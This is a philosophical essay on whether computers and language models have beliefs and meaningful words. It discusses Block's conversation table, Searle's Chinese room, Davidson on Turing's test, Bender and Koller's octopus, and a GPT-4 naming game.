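In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses these numbers to defend Turing's test. He first asks how a few conversations could reveal a general capacity. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it does so in three-quarters of 100 conversations chosen at random is less than about 1 in 500. For 1,000 conversations, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that does this well almost certainly has the general capacity, and if it relies on a table, the table must cover at least half of all possible conversations.

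Shieber then asks how long a conversation has to be before no such table could exist. He calculates from the physics of very small distances that the accessible universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, though a better estimate is 10¹²⁰. English carries about five bits of information per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of ordinary passages by about 32. That number passes 10²⁰⁰ at about 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a conversation of 800 words would be long enough to rule out the table.

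So a real machine that can talk sensibly about anything for several minutes is not working from a complete table. But Shieber agrees with Block that the table is conceptually possible, and this is all Block needs, because his opponent claims to say what intelligence is, not just what usually accompanies it. Even if every animal with a heart also had kidneys, having a heart would not be the same as having kidneys, because we can describe an animal with only one of them. Turing can avoid the objection if he meant only to offer a good practical test, but Dennett can't avoid it this way, because his claim was about what it is to have beliefs.

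Block also suggested that the table might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that the limit on information holds however finely matter divides. Shieber seems to have the stronger case, but the argument against Dennett doesn't depend on who is right.

### Whose intelligence, and for how long?

An interpretivist might say that the machine's replies reveal a rational mind, but that the mind belongs to the programmers. In a similar example from Block, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. The skill behind his excellent moves is theirs. On the best interpretation of the whole arrangement, Aunt Bertha's wit likewise belongs to the programmers, and the machine is a slow way of delivering their messages.

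Block thought that engineers could make a machine intelligent in its own right, rather than one that only repeats its programmers' thinking, by giving it general methods for learning and solving problems. McDermott points out that a chess program can find a forced win that its author could never have seen, so the author cannot have put that win into the program.

The reply fails, however, if there are no programmers. In a footnote, Block imagines the same machine coming into existence by cosmic accident. It behaves and searches for replies exactly as before, and he thinks it is just as unintelligent. Davidson could agree that it has no thoughts, as he did about Swampman, because its words have no history of use. But that explanation applies equally to Swampman, who has a fully working human brain, so it does not identify anything wrong with looking up answers.

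Another reply is that the machine fails without a time limit. The programmers have to know how long the conversation can last, and a table made for one hour contains no replies to anything said after that. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. One might reply that, unlike the machine, we could go on forever if we had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. Block happily accepts this, because we can know it only from the mechanisms that produce our speech. Someone who defines intelligence by what those mechanisms would do under better conditions is no longer defining it by behaviour.

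### States that play the wrong roles

Suppose the interrogator says that his name is Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it. Later he might ask for his name, for its first letter, or whether he has the same name as the machine's nephew. In a person, one belief would help produce all three answers, and forgetting the name would affect all three. The machine stores a separate reply for each question, so an engineer could erase one without changing the others.

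The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson made a related objection in a 2007 textbook. As McDermott quotes them, the state behind an early reply "plays the wrong kind of role" in causing the state behind a later one. The early state does have some effect, because the next reply depends on the machine's position in its tree. But that position stands for the whole conversation so far, and no part of it carries the name in a form the machine could combine with other information.

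McDermott thinks the difference is one of detail. He supposes that psychologists have written a program that models Aunt Bertha's thinking and has whatever beliefs she has. Programmers often speed up a program by writing out repeated steps one after another instead of using a loop. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, one could in principle keep rewriting the model in this way until it was only a list of what to print after each possible series of remarks. This would produce Block's table without anyone thinking up the replies. No step would change the program's replies, and McDermott asks at which step the beliefs disappear.

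There may be no exact step, just as there is no exact hair whose loss makes a man bald. But the rewriting does remove the single record of Pradeep's name that served every question about it, and scatters that record's effects over an enormous number of separate instructions. McDermott's argument makes it harder to dismiss the table at a glance, but it does not show that rewriting preserves beliefs as well as replies.

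### What interpretivists concede

These considerations suggest that an interpretivist should require inner states that play the roles of beliefs and desires, as Lewis did for Karl. Williams's theory also needs suitable inner states to interpret. Block's machine would then have no beliefs, even though its answers sound like Aunt Bertha's.

Other interpretivists would have to change their view. The machine seems to have beliefs by Dennett's test for real patterns, since anyone who knows Aunt Bertha can predict its replies without copying out the table. Dennett commented on an early version of Block's paper in 1978 and suggested an amendment, under which a system is intelligent only if it replies sensibly without an explosive growth in the search it has to do. Block answered that this condition is arbitrary and already concerns what happens inside the system. Shieber defends it as a precise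 way of ruling out memorised answers, but agrees that it goes beyond behaviour. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* quotes Chalmers's recent definition of interpretivism, which mentions only behaviour. Block's machine would have many of what Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs, which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something, whether or not it really believes it.

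To require inner states with the right roles is to concede that causes matter to whether something has beliefs, but not that causal links with the world fix what those beliefs are about. An interpreter could look inside Karl, find states that combine to produce his actions, and still need rational fit to decide whether one of them is about rain. Block's argument gives Fodor and Dretske no special support here, because he thinks the machine lacks richness of processing, not a connection with rain or rabbits. Their theories also need inner states that recur on different occasions, such as a symbol that dogs regularly cause, and a table of complete histories does not obviously contain any.

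The requirement is hard to state precisely because it has to include Block's Martians but exclude the table. A computer might also work out what Ana would say from a description of her psychological mechanisms. Its states could then correspond closely to hers, and an interpretivist who requires only that states play the right roles should probably count it as having her beliefs. In 1981 Block suggested that such a computer was arguably not intelligent, but Shieber reports that Block later thought this went too far.

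### Why a language model is not a complete table

A language model with ten trillion weights of 16 bits each would store 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 1.6 × 10¹⁷ four-word strings, so the model could not have even one bit for each. Its training text also could not have contained the answers to most longer questions. Ten trillion words of text contain at most ten trillion different 100-word passages, but if each word carries five bits of information, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ ordinary passages of that length. When such a model replies sensibly to a long question that nobody has asked before, it must be using some procedure that works for many questions.

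That procedure need not involve understanding. ELIZA was about 200 lines long and could respond to any sentence. Block thought that a smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well in Turing's test as most people, who get bored and misread things. McDermott doubts that a few tricks would shrink the table much. One obvious way to shrink it is to store the interrogator's name once and insert it wherever a reply needs it, instead of keeping a separate branch for every name. But a program that does this has a state that works in some ways like a belief about the name, so the more it uses such methods, the less it resembles Block's machine.

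A pocket calculator that multiplies eight-digit numbers doesn't store the roughly 10¹⁶ possible products, yet few people would say it understands multiplication. A language model's procedure is far more elaborate, but we can't tell from its size alone whether the model's words have content for it, or whether it uses that content in inference and action.

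## Searle's Chinese room and Davidson on Turing's test

Block argued that looking up answers involves no intelligence. A year earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) had made the broader claim that no computer program is enough for understanding, however it works. His main example was a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored general information about restaurants.

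Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", his name for using computers as tools to study the mind.

### The room

Searle imagines being locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and might not be able to tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He follows a rule book, written in English, to work out which symbols to pass out when others come in, recognising them by shape alone. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he passes out answers. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well. He understands the English stories, but not a word of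 the Chinese ones.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols according to their shapes.
2. A person could follow any such rules, and give all the right answers, without knowing what the symbols mean.
3. If running a program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran it would understand.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

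In linguists' terms, a program has syntax but no semantics. The lecture notes *Searle* support this by arguing that the same system of symbols always allows indefinitely many interpretations, as the reshuffled names and predicates illustrated. But the firing of Ana's neurons, described as a mere pattern, also allows many interpretations. The argument therefore shows that something besides a formal pattern must fix meaning, but not what that is.

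Some researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either, because it would be a part of him. This does not follow without a further premise, since parts often have properties the whole lacks, as when a heavy man has fingers that weigh little.

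Searle also considered the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if input, output and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, because we can describe digestion as information processing. Defenders of the systems reply can say that the stomach doesn't answer questions about restaurants, however we describe its digestion. But neither side gives an independent reason for its view of what the Chinese subsystem knows.

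An interpretivist has a different reason to agree with Searle about the man outdoors. If someone hands the man a note in Chinese warning that the building behind him is about to collapse, he follows the rules and writes back that he will move away at once, and then stays where he is. He is like the tourist in Budapest, whose Hungarian sentence had no effect on what she did. But when the man is in the room, the people outside see only his answers, so they cannot compare what he writes with what he does.

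### A camera for the room

The "robot reply", which Searle heard at Yale, was to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Its symbols would then have causal links with actual hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that causal theories of reference favour this kind of answer.

Searle pointed out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that thinking takes more than symbol manipulation, but he denied that the new links would help. If he were in the room inside the robot, some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the robot's legs. He would not know this, and he would still only be following rules about shapes. He concluded that the robot had no beliefs.

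A causal theorist can reply that the man's ignorance is irrelevant. No part of a frog knows that signals from the optic nerve come from an eye, and neither Dretske nor Millikan thinks any part has to know this for the frog's states to have content. Searle's answer works only if understanding has to belong to whoever handles the symbols.

Searle admitted that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, we would find it irresistible to credit it with beliefs. He thought we should change our minds if we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. Dennett would see no need to, because we can use the intentional stance to predict the robot's behaviour equally well before and after we learn how it works.

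### What brains are supposed to add

Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, distinguishes Searle's attack on strong AI from Searle's positive view. The attack supports the claim that symbol manipulation is not enough for content. The positive view is that anything with content must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Fodor and Dretske can accept the first claim and reject the second, because they think the right relations to the world would supply what the program lacks.

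Searle called the second claim a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce thoughts. It is trivial if it means only that whatever produces thoughts must be able to produce them. But he also held that stones, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff to have thoughts, which is not trivial. To support this, he imagined a man who turns valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Chinese answers come out at the end, but Searle found it absurd to say that the man, the pipes, or the two together understood the answers. He concluded that a simulation of the brain copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce thoughts. The example does not show what this power is.

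Searle compared thought with lactation and photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, or a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone. But a computer that simulates someone adding two numbers produces the actual sum. Searle replied that an adding machine does not know that "4" means 4. The comparison with milk therefore helps his case only if we already agree that thinking is more like making milk than like finding a sum.

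Searle allowed that Martians might think with a different chemistry, and that people might one day build a thinking machine. He regarded both as empirical questions and did not claim that only neurons could produce thought.

### An interrogator who sees only words

Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years, a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes. In his 1990 essay "Turing's Test", Davidson thought the prediction was probably right, but that success over a short time could depend too much on tricks. *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* (Akoğlan, 2024) describes an example from a 1991 contest, where a program called PC Therapist convinced five of the ten judges that it was human by making whimsical remarks, although its conversation was largely incoherent.

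Davidson therefore dropped Turing's comparison between a machine and a person. He asked how an interrogator could tell, from typed answers alone, whether a single hidden object was thinking. He granted that if the answers are in good English and show knowledge of the world, some thinking must have produced them. But the thinking might be that of a programmer who knew which words go with which things and gave the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. In that case the machine would mean nothing by its answers, even though they would have a meaning.

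Davidson argued that we can find this out about a person in two ways. We can see that she is human and infer that she learned her words in the usual way, or we can watch what in the world prompts her to use them. Turing's test rules out both. If Kurt's interpreter had received his sentences only through a cable, she might have learned which German sentences he accepts together, but not that any of them were about rain. Davidson thought Turing was right to rely on outward evidence, but that his test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed".

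Davidson wanted the interpreter to be able to see the object. It would need a body that responds to many of the things she can perceive, and she would need to watch it respond. Even this might not be enough. Suppose engineers have just built a robot that says "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes near. Davidson compared it with a person who has met only "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this person sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. The new robot has met neither dogs nor cogs, so Davidson saw no reason to think it meant anything by the word. He drew the same conclusion about Swampman, who also has no past.

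A thinker also needs many beliefs to have any. Davidson's example was a computer that tells travellers that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. The computer doesn't know this unless it knows what a flight is and that Tuesday is a day of the week. Davidson thought programmers could in principle supply everything missing, and he saw no reason why an artificial object could not think.

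### Two people and a lion

If the causes of someone's words help fix their meaning, an interpreter has to decide which causes matter, much as Dretske had to explain why the frog's state is about the fly rather than the light. The philosopher Tyler Burge proposed that a perceptual belief is about its normal cause. Davidson objected that when Ana sees a lion, the light and her nerve signals are also normal causes of her belief. We naturally choose the lion because we have a concept of lions and no concept of the patterns of nerve signals that lions produce, but this explanation relies on the concept whose content we are trying to explain.

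In Davidson's solution, which he called triangulation, two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other. For example, Ana and Kurt see a lion, and each hides behind a tree in sight of the other. Each can now connect the lion with the other's reaction. If this happens often enough, Kurt may hide when Ana does, even if he has not seen the lion. Then one evening, in poor light, both see the same lion, but Kurt mistakenly reacts as he usually does to a gazelle.

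The second person helps in two ways. Ana and Kurt receive different light and have different nerves, so the nearest cause their reactions share is the lion. Each also gives the other a standard to check reactions against. Davidson contrasted this with an octopus that has learned to respond differently to the letters V and W. If it picks the V when it should pick the W, we call this an error because we know what we were training it to do. The octopus's behaviour fits some other rule, just as Ana's past sums fit quus.

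Davidson also used triangulation to criticise Kripke's appeal to other people. If a pupil's answer differs from his teacher's, the disagreement alone does not show whether he has misapplied her concept or correctly applied a different one. Kripke's arithmetical examples also lack an object that both people can respond to. Even with such an object, one sentence may not be enough to tell. A learner who says "That's a cow" about a bull may be making a mistake or may use "cow" for both sexes. Davidson suggested looking at how she uses related sentences, such as "That's an udder".

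Davidson claimed that triangulation is necessary for having concepts, not that it is sufficient. Even the claim that it is necessary is open to doubt. Someone living alone might run from a dark shape at dusk and find in the morning that it was a bush. She would seem to have discovered her mistake without help. Davidson could reply that she must grasp the difference between how things seem and how they are before she can see it as a mistake. But he admitted that the story about the lion does not fully explain how anyone comes to grasp this difference, so it is unclear why she would need other people to grasp it.

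On this account, Davidson, a leading interpretivist, makes causal contact part of what makes an interpretation correct. He and Dretske can agree that a machine with no suitable link to dogs has no thoughts about dogs, but they disagree about how to choose among the links. Davidson chose the causes that speaker and interpreter both respond to, and he still required the speaker's other attitudes to make rational sense. He also disagreed with Searle, because he thought a camera would help if the robot also had the right history and companions.

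Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, objects that a lack of causal links deprives a machine of some concepts without preventing it from thinking. A brain in a vat could not think about Socrates if it had never had any connection to him, but it could still dream of a pink elephant or do mathematics. Kuczynski thinks it would also have the concept of a leg, because one can understand what legs do without ever having contact with one. A copy of Einstein's brain would certainly not be stupid. Kuczynski concludes that if someone insists such a brain cannot grasp any propositions, we should stop defining intelligence as skill with propositions.

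This is a good objection to concluding that the brain has no thoughts because it lacks some concepts. Davidson would answer that its ideas of legs and elephants also need a history, and he and Kuczynski then disagree about whether a brain without a history could think. The objection does not affect Davidson's criticism of Turing's test, because an interrogator who received typed messages from the brain would still not know what its words meant. Kuczynski leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks.

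### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a similar argument to language models. They argued that a system trained only on form, the marks or sounds of a language, cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. Once it can predict B's replies, it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk easily. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Then an angry bear chases A, who asks how to fight it off with a couple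 of sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

Bender and Koller make claims about both what the octopus understands and what it can do. They note that Searle assumed the symbol manipulation could be perfect, whereas they expect a system trained on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the problem of the bear and the sticks, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

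The prediction about behaviour has not held up well, since current chatbots give sensible answers to requests like A's. They have a large advantage over the octopus, which had only one couple's letters, because their training text includes survival guides, physics textbooks and many descriptions of bears. But their useful replies do not refute the claim about understanding, because Searle's man also gives useful replies.

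Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate by distinguishing inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text bear on one another, from referential semantics, which connects text with the world. He finds five positions in the literature:

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
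| Internal structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal states are organised like the world |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, through the people whose words it learned from |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on people's feedback |

Søgaard defends a sixth position, on which both internal structure and outside causes give language models reference. He argues that models are too small to rely on memory alone, and he cites experiments in which researchers matched the internal states of models for different languages without using any translations. This is possible because the states for "dog", "cat" and "bridge" have much the same arrangement as those for their German counterparts. Researchers have matched language models with image models in a similar way.

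This is evidence against the view that such models learn only which word forms follow which. It is weaker evidence that their words refer to anything, because a map of one island might happen to fit another without being a map of it. Søgaard calls what these matches support "weak" referential semantics, since they connect one representation with another. But the match is hardly a coincidence, because people who had seen dogs wrote the text. Anyone who explains the match this way is appealing to causal history.

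Søgaard objects to the view that only chatbots refer, on the grounds that training on feedback might leave an already excellent model unchanged. The view would then imply that, of two identical models, only the one that had gone through this training used words that referred to anything. He finds this absurd. But Davidson accepted this kind of difference between himself and Swampman, so the objection works only against people who reject such differences.

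### Systems that see and act

Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems trained only to predict strings of symbols. The leading chatbots of 2025 and 2026 do not fit this description, because they are also trained on images and on people's judgements of their answers. Many can also search for information, or write a program, run it and read the result. A chatbot that runs its own code receives the results, unlike the model in another of Bender and Koller's examples, which is trained on Java programs without being shown what any of them does.

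The premise that the system has only form is therefore false of these chatbots, so the argument cannot show that they lack meaning, though they may still lack it. Searle would say that a photograph reaches the network as more numbers, just as the robot's camera gave him more Chinese symbols. A causal theorist would ask whether the network's states have come to carry information about dogs, or to have the function of doing so. Captioned photographs of dogs seem relevant to that question, because dogs affected the cameras and people who recognised dogs wrote the captions. A network trained on them is better placed to have such states than Davidson's new robot.

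Something like triangulation is possible too. Ana can photograph an animal, ask the chatbot what it is, and correct the answer if she knows better. She and the chatbot are then responding, at least indirectly, to the same animal. But the network's weights don't change during the conversation, so her correction affects later answers only while the chatbot's input includes it or a stored note of it. Akoğlan concluded in 2024 that sophisticated language models challenge Davidson's objection without overcoming it. That view remains reasonable for a chatbot that only exchanges text with strangers, but it is less clearly right for a system that looks at things and acts on them with the same people for months.

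### Consciousness as the source of content

Searle's 1980 argument relies on what the man in the room knows, and Searle says little in it about consciousness. He later argued that a state has original content only if it is conscious or could become conscious. One of his reasons was that a person may want water without wanting H2O, even though they are the same substance, just as Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet. Searle thought that facts about the person's behaviour and neurons could not determine which the person wants, but that the person's conscious point of view could.

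Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that conscious experience by itself fixes much of the content of our thoughts. A Hungarian waiter and a tourist may hear the same sentence, but hearing it with understanding is a different experience. On their view, a brain in a vat with exactly Ana's experiences would share much of what she thinks, although thoughts about particular people or substances such as water also depend on the outside world. Their view supports Kuczynski's verdict about such brains.

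Pautz, who criticised Williams for allowing beliefs to diverge from experience, gives consciousness a more limited role. He holds that sensory experience has content in its own right, and that rational interpretation then determines what the person believes and wants. Williams's theory is similar but starts from biological function instead of experience.

If any of these views is right, a machine without consciousness has no thoughts of its own, whatever it says and whatever cameras it has, and its sentences have only derived content. On Pautz's version, a rational interpretation starts from experiences, and the machine would have none. Consciousness alone might not be enough, since the man in the Chinese room is conscious and still doesn't understand Chinese. The machine would also need experiences that give its words content.

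An interpretivist can reply that we have no use for a kind of content that makes no difference to how anyone could understand a speaker. In "Representation and Interpretation", another essay from 1990, Davidson wrote that he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. He added that "what we could not interpret is not thought". On this approach, if a machine had the right history and made sense in all its dealings with people and things, there would be no further question about whether it had thoughts.

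Kripke's sceptic also replies that even if Ana had a special feeling whenever she meant plus, it is hard to see how she could work out from a feeling, such as a particular kind of headache, that she should answer 125 rather than 5. Horgan and Tienson would say that the experience of thinking, unlike a headache, already has content. That avoids the problem, but it takes as basic the content that Fodor and Lewis wanted to explain.

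Interpretivists who have changed their view to exclude Block's table will find Davidson's reply harder to use. They already allow that differences inside a system can matter, so they need a separate reason for saying that how a system's inner states are organised is relevant but whether those states are conscious is not.

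## A chatbot that coins a name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), describe a guessing game with GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. The prompt told it to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the eighteenth century, attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, played a critical role in the Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, took part in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre.

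We can ask whether the words "Marion Starlight" refer to anyone, whether GPT-4 referred to anyone by using them, and whether it understood what it wrote, and the answers can differ. The words in a photocopied biography refer to Robespierre, although the photocopier does not refer to him or understand anything. If the tourist in Budapest found her Hungarian sentence under the heading "Allergies", she means to tell the waiter that she has an allergy, but she doesn't understand the words she reads out.

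### Meaning passed on as a library passes it on

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald add the claim that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and call the combined view bibliotechnism. If bibliotechnism is correct, a model's words can have only derivative meaning, inherited from words a person wrote. Derivative meaning is a kind of derived intentionality, but nobody has to intend the copy. If a page of the biography blows into a faulty photocopier and triggers it, the copies are still about Robespierre.

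Language models also write new sentences. To explain how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider simpler programs. One copies single words at random from its training text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, because it is a copy of a word that did. But if the program printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be a fluke, like letters the wind has blown into the sand. Another program copies a whole sentence but replaces each name with a different one from the same text. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

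Preserving grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by following the language's conventions. As a rough test, we can ask whether a model would write intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and gibberish after training on gibberish. Current models pass this test, so their new sentences can inherit the meanings of individual words from earlier uses, and the way those words combine to make sense from the intelligibility of the training text.

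This explanation does not cover "Marion Starlight". If GPT-4 did what the prompt asked, nobody had ever used that name for Robespierre, so the name could not inherit its reference from earlier use. In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, someone asks a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and describe the picture using those names, so the things named are new as well as the names. Lederman and Mahowald did not report a trial of this task, but they judged from related experiments that models could do it.

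### Four people who might supply the reference

A defender of the library view has to identify a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

The first is the people who rate a model's answers during training. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that this feedback can connect a model's words with the world. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without such training also write apparently meaningful text, and conjecture that these models could play the guessing game well enough. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, adds that feedback is a relatively marginal procedure, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model's words have meaning. That argument is somewhat weaker now that developers put more of their effort into posttraining.

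Perhaps the makers of the model supply the intention. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the display refers to that temperature because the maker intended each reading to stand for a temperature. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds an identical model as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd that, on this view, only the second model's new names would mean anything.

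The person who writes the prompt might intend the new name to refer to whoever the answer best describes. To rule this out, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that feeds random strings of words to the model and happens to produce the game's instructions. They think the name in the answer would still refer to Robespierre, even though nobody intended it to. This verdict is less secure than they suggest, because by their own account a sentence that a program assembles at random is meaningless, so the model would be answering a request that nobody had made.

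They think readers are the most promising candidates. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that theories of meaning have been modelled too closely on human beings. (They have since argued that chatbots have minds, but their 2021 theory does not require this.) As Lederman and Mahowald describe the theory, the right interpretation of a text is the one that would give its reader the most knowledge. This resembles Williamson's rule for interpreting people, except that the knowledge is the reader's. The theory also seems to exclude letters the wind has made, because they are too random to teach anyone anything.

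Lederman and Mahowald object by imagining a species of frog that croaks only on nights before rain, with a croak that happens to sound like "rain". An English speaker could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog has not used an English word. They allow that someone might repair the theory.

The training text is a better candidate than this list suggests, because it contained the facts about Robespierre, though not the name "Marion Starlight". Cappelen and Dever also propose that a system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of a set of information it received in training. The facts that GPT-4 attached to the name presumably came from texts about Robespierre, so on this proposal the name correctly refers to him, without appeal to anyone's intentions. The proposal doesn't cover the drawing, since no training text was about it. A causal theorist could say that the drawing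 itself caused the later description, but would then have to explain which causes determine reference.

### Accuracy, power and tractability

A person who played the game would present no puzzle. According to Kripke, someone introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular individual. Ana would think of Robespierre and decide to call him Marion Starlight. GPT-4 could have done the same if it had intentions, and an interpretivist can say that it had them if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald give three criteria for a good explanation of this kind:

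- Accuracy: its predictions are mostly correct.
- Power: it makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances, which we can identify without already knowing what will happen.
- Tractability: its predictions are easy to work out.

Someone might explain an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground. This explanation is easy to give but has no predictive power, because we can tell that the apple has the desire only by watching it fall. Explaining the fall by gravity takes more work but predicts far more. Unlike the apple's desire, Ana's desire for a coffee helps us predict more than the purchase it explains. We can expect that she won't want another after several cups but may want one tomorrow.

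Suppose Weizenbaum's program ELIZA convinced someone for an hour that it had beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald hold that she would be wrong. She could also predict the program's mistakes if she supposed instead that it looked up its replies, so this explanation is more accurate and more powerful.

A chatbot is different. If Ana tells it that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, it might answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Its weights and training explain this answer correctly, but nobody could use them to predict it. Ana can predict much of it by supposing that the chatbot believes Lu is a historian of France and has some general beliefs about professors. Even if the chatbot invents a job for Lu at Harvard, she can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. The hypothesis that it has these beliefs would fail if it contradicted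 itself about everything, but not if it had only occasional lapses. Likewise, people have beliefs even though those beliefs do not explain why they shiver or make slips of the tongue.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the coined names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the interpretivist's sense. They stress that this sense requires no consciousness and no particular inner states. This makes their view, like Dennett's, vulnerable to Block's counterexample of the table of conversations, because the easiest way to predict the table's replies is to credit it with Aunt Bertha's beliefs.

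Another tractable explanation is that the chatbot writes what a well-informed person would write without believing any of it, as an actor can speak a historian's lines. This explanation uses the psychology of an imaginary person and makes almost the same predictions about Lu. To choose between the two explanations, Ana would have to find cases in which the chatbot's behaviour depends on more than the character it is playing.

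The example also assumes that there is a fact about who Marion Starlight is. Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon sat on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. The paranoia suggests Robespierre, but most of the description fits all three. If Ana had written it, her choice at the start of the game would determine whom the name referred to. GPT-4 produced its answer one token at a time and may never have selected a particular person. An interpretivist could ask it whether Marion Starlight came from Arras, as Robespierre did, but its answer might determine whom the name refers to only from then on. Many newer chatbots write notes before they answer. If the notes included Robespierre's name, there would be much better reason to think that the coined name referred to him.

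### The argument that the words are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that meaning requires intentions but deny that language models have the right ones. In one of their examples, a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." In fact it is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. They think most people would judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat her word refers to, even though her listeners have good reason to think she means a cricket bat.

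Many other expressions depend on the speaker in a similar way. "Malik is quite tall" may be true if Sita is comparing Malik with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with adults. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker needs some intention to connect her words with one set of conventions. She can have this intention without thinking about it. A child has it if her concept of the flying mammal leads her to say "bat".

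They give several reasons for denying that a language model has even such implicit intentions. The program that divides text into tokens selects common strings of letters, which need not be units of meaning. "Bat" gets the same numerical code whether it occurs in a text about caves or cricket. Engineers train the model only to predict tokens, and they can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its design identifies its data as language.

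The point about "bat" applies only to the first step of processing. As Grindrod explains, a transformer, the design that current models use, repeatedly adjusts the code for each word based on the surrounding words. The state that leads a model to write "bat" can therefore differ between an answer about mammals and one about cricket. The argument from prediction comes close to the redescription fallacy, because it infers what the trained model lacks from what the training rewarded. People also have thoughts about what they see and hear, even though nerve impulses carry no labels identifying them as sight or sound.

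Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still ask what would make one of the model's states about flying mammals rather than anything else, but the same question arises for Sita. Their explanation of her intention assumes that her two concepts already refer to the two kinds of bat. It doesn't explain how concepts refer, which is what Fodor, Millikan and Lewis try to do.

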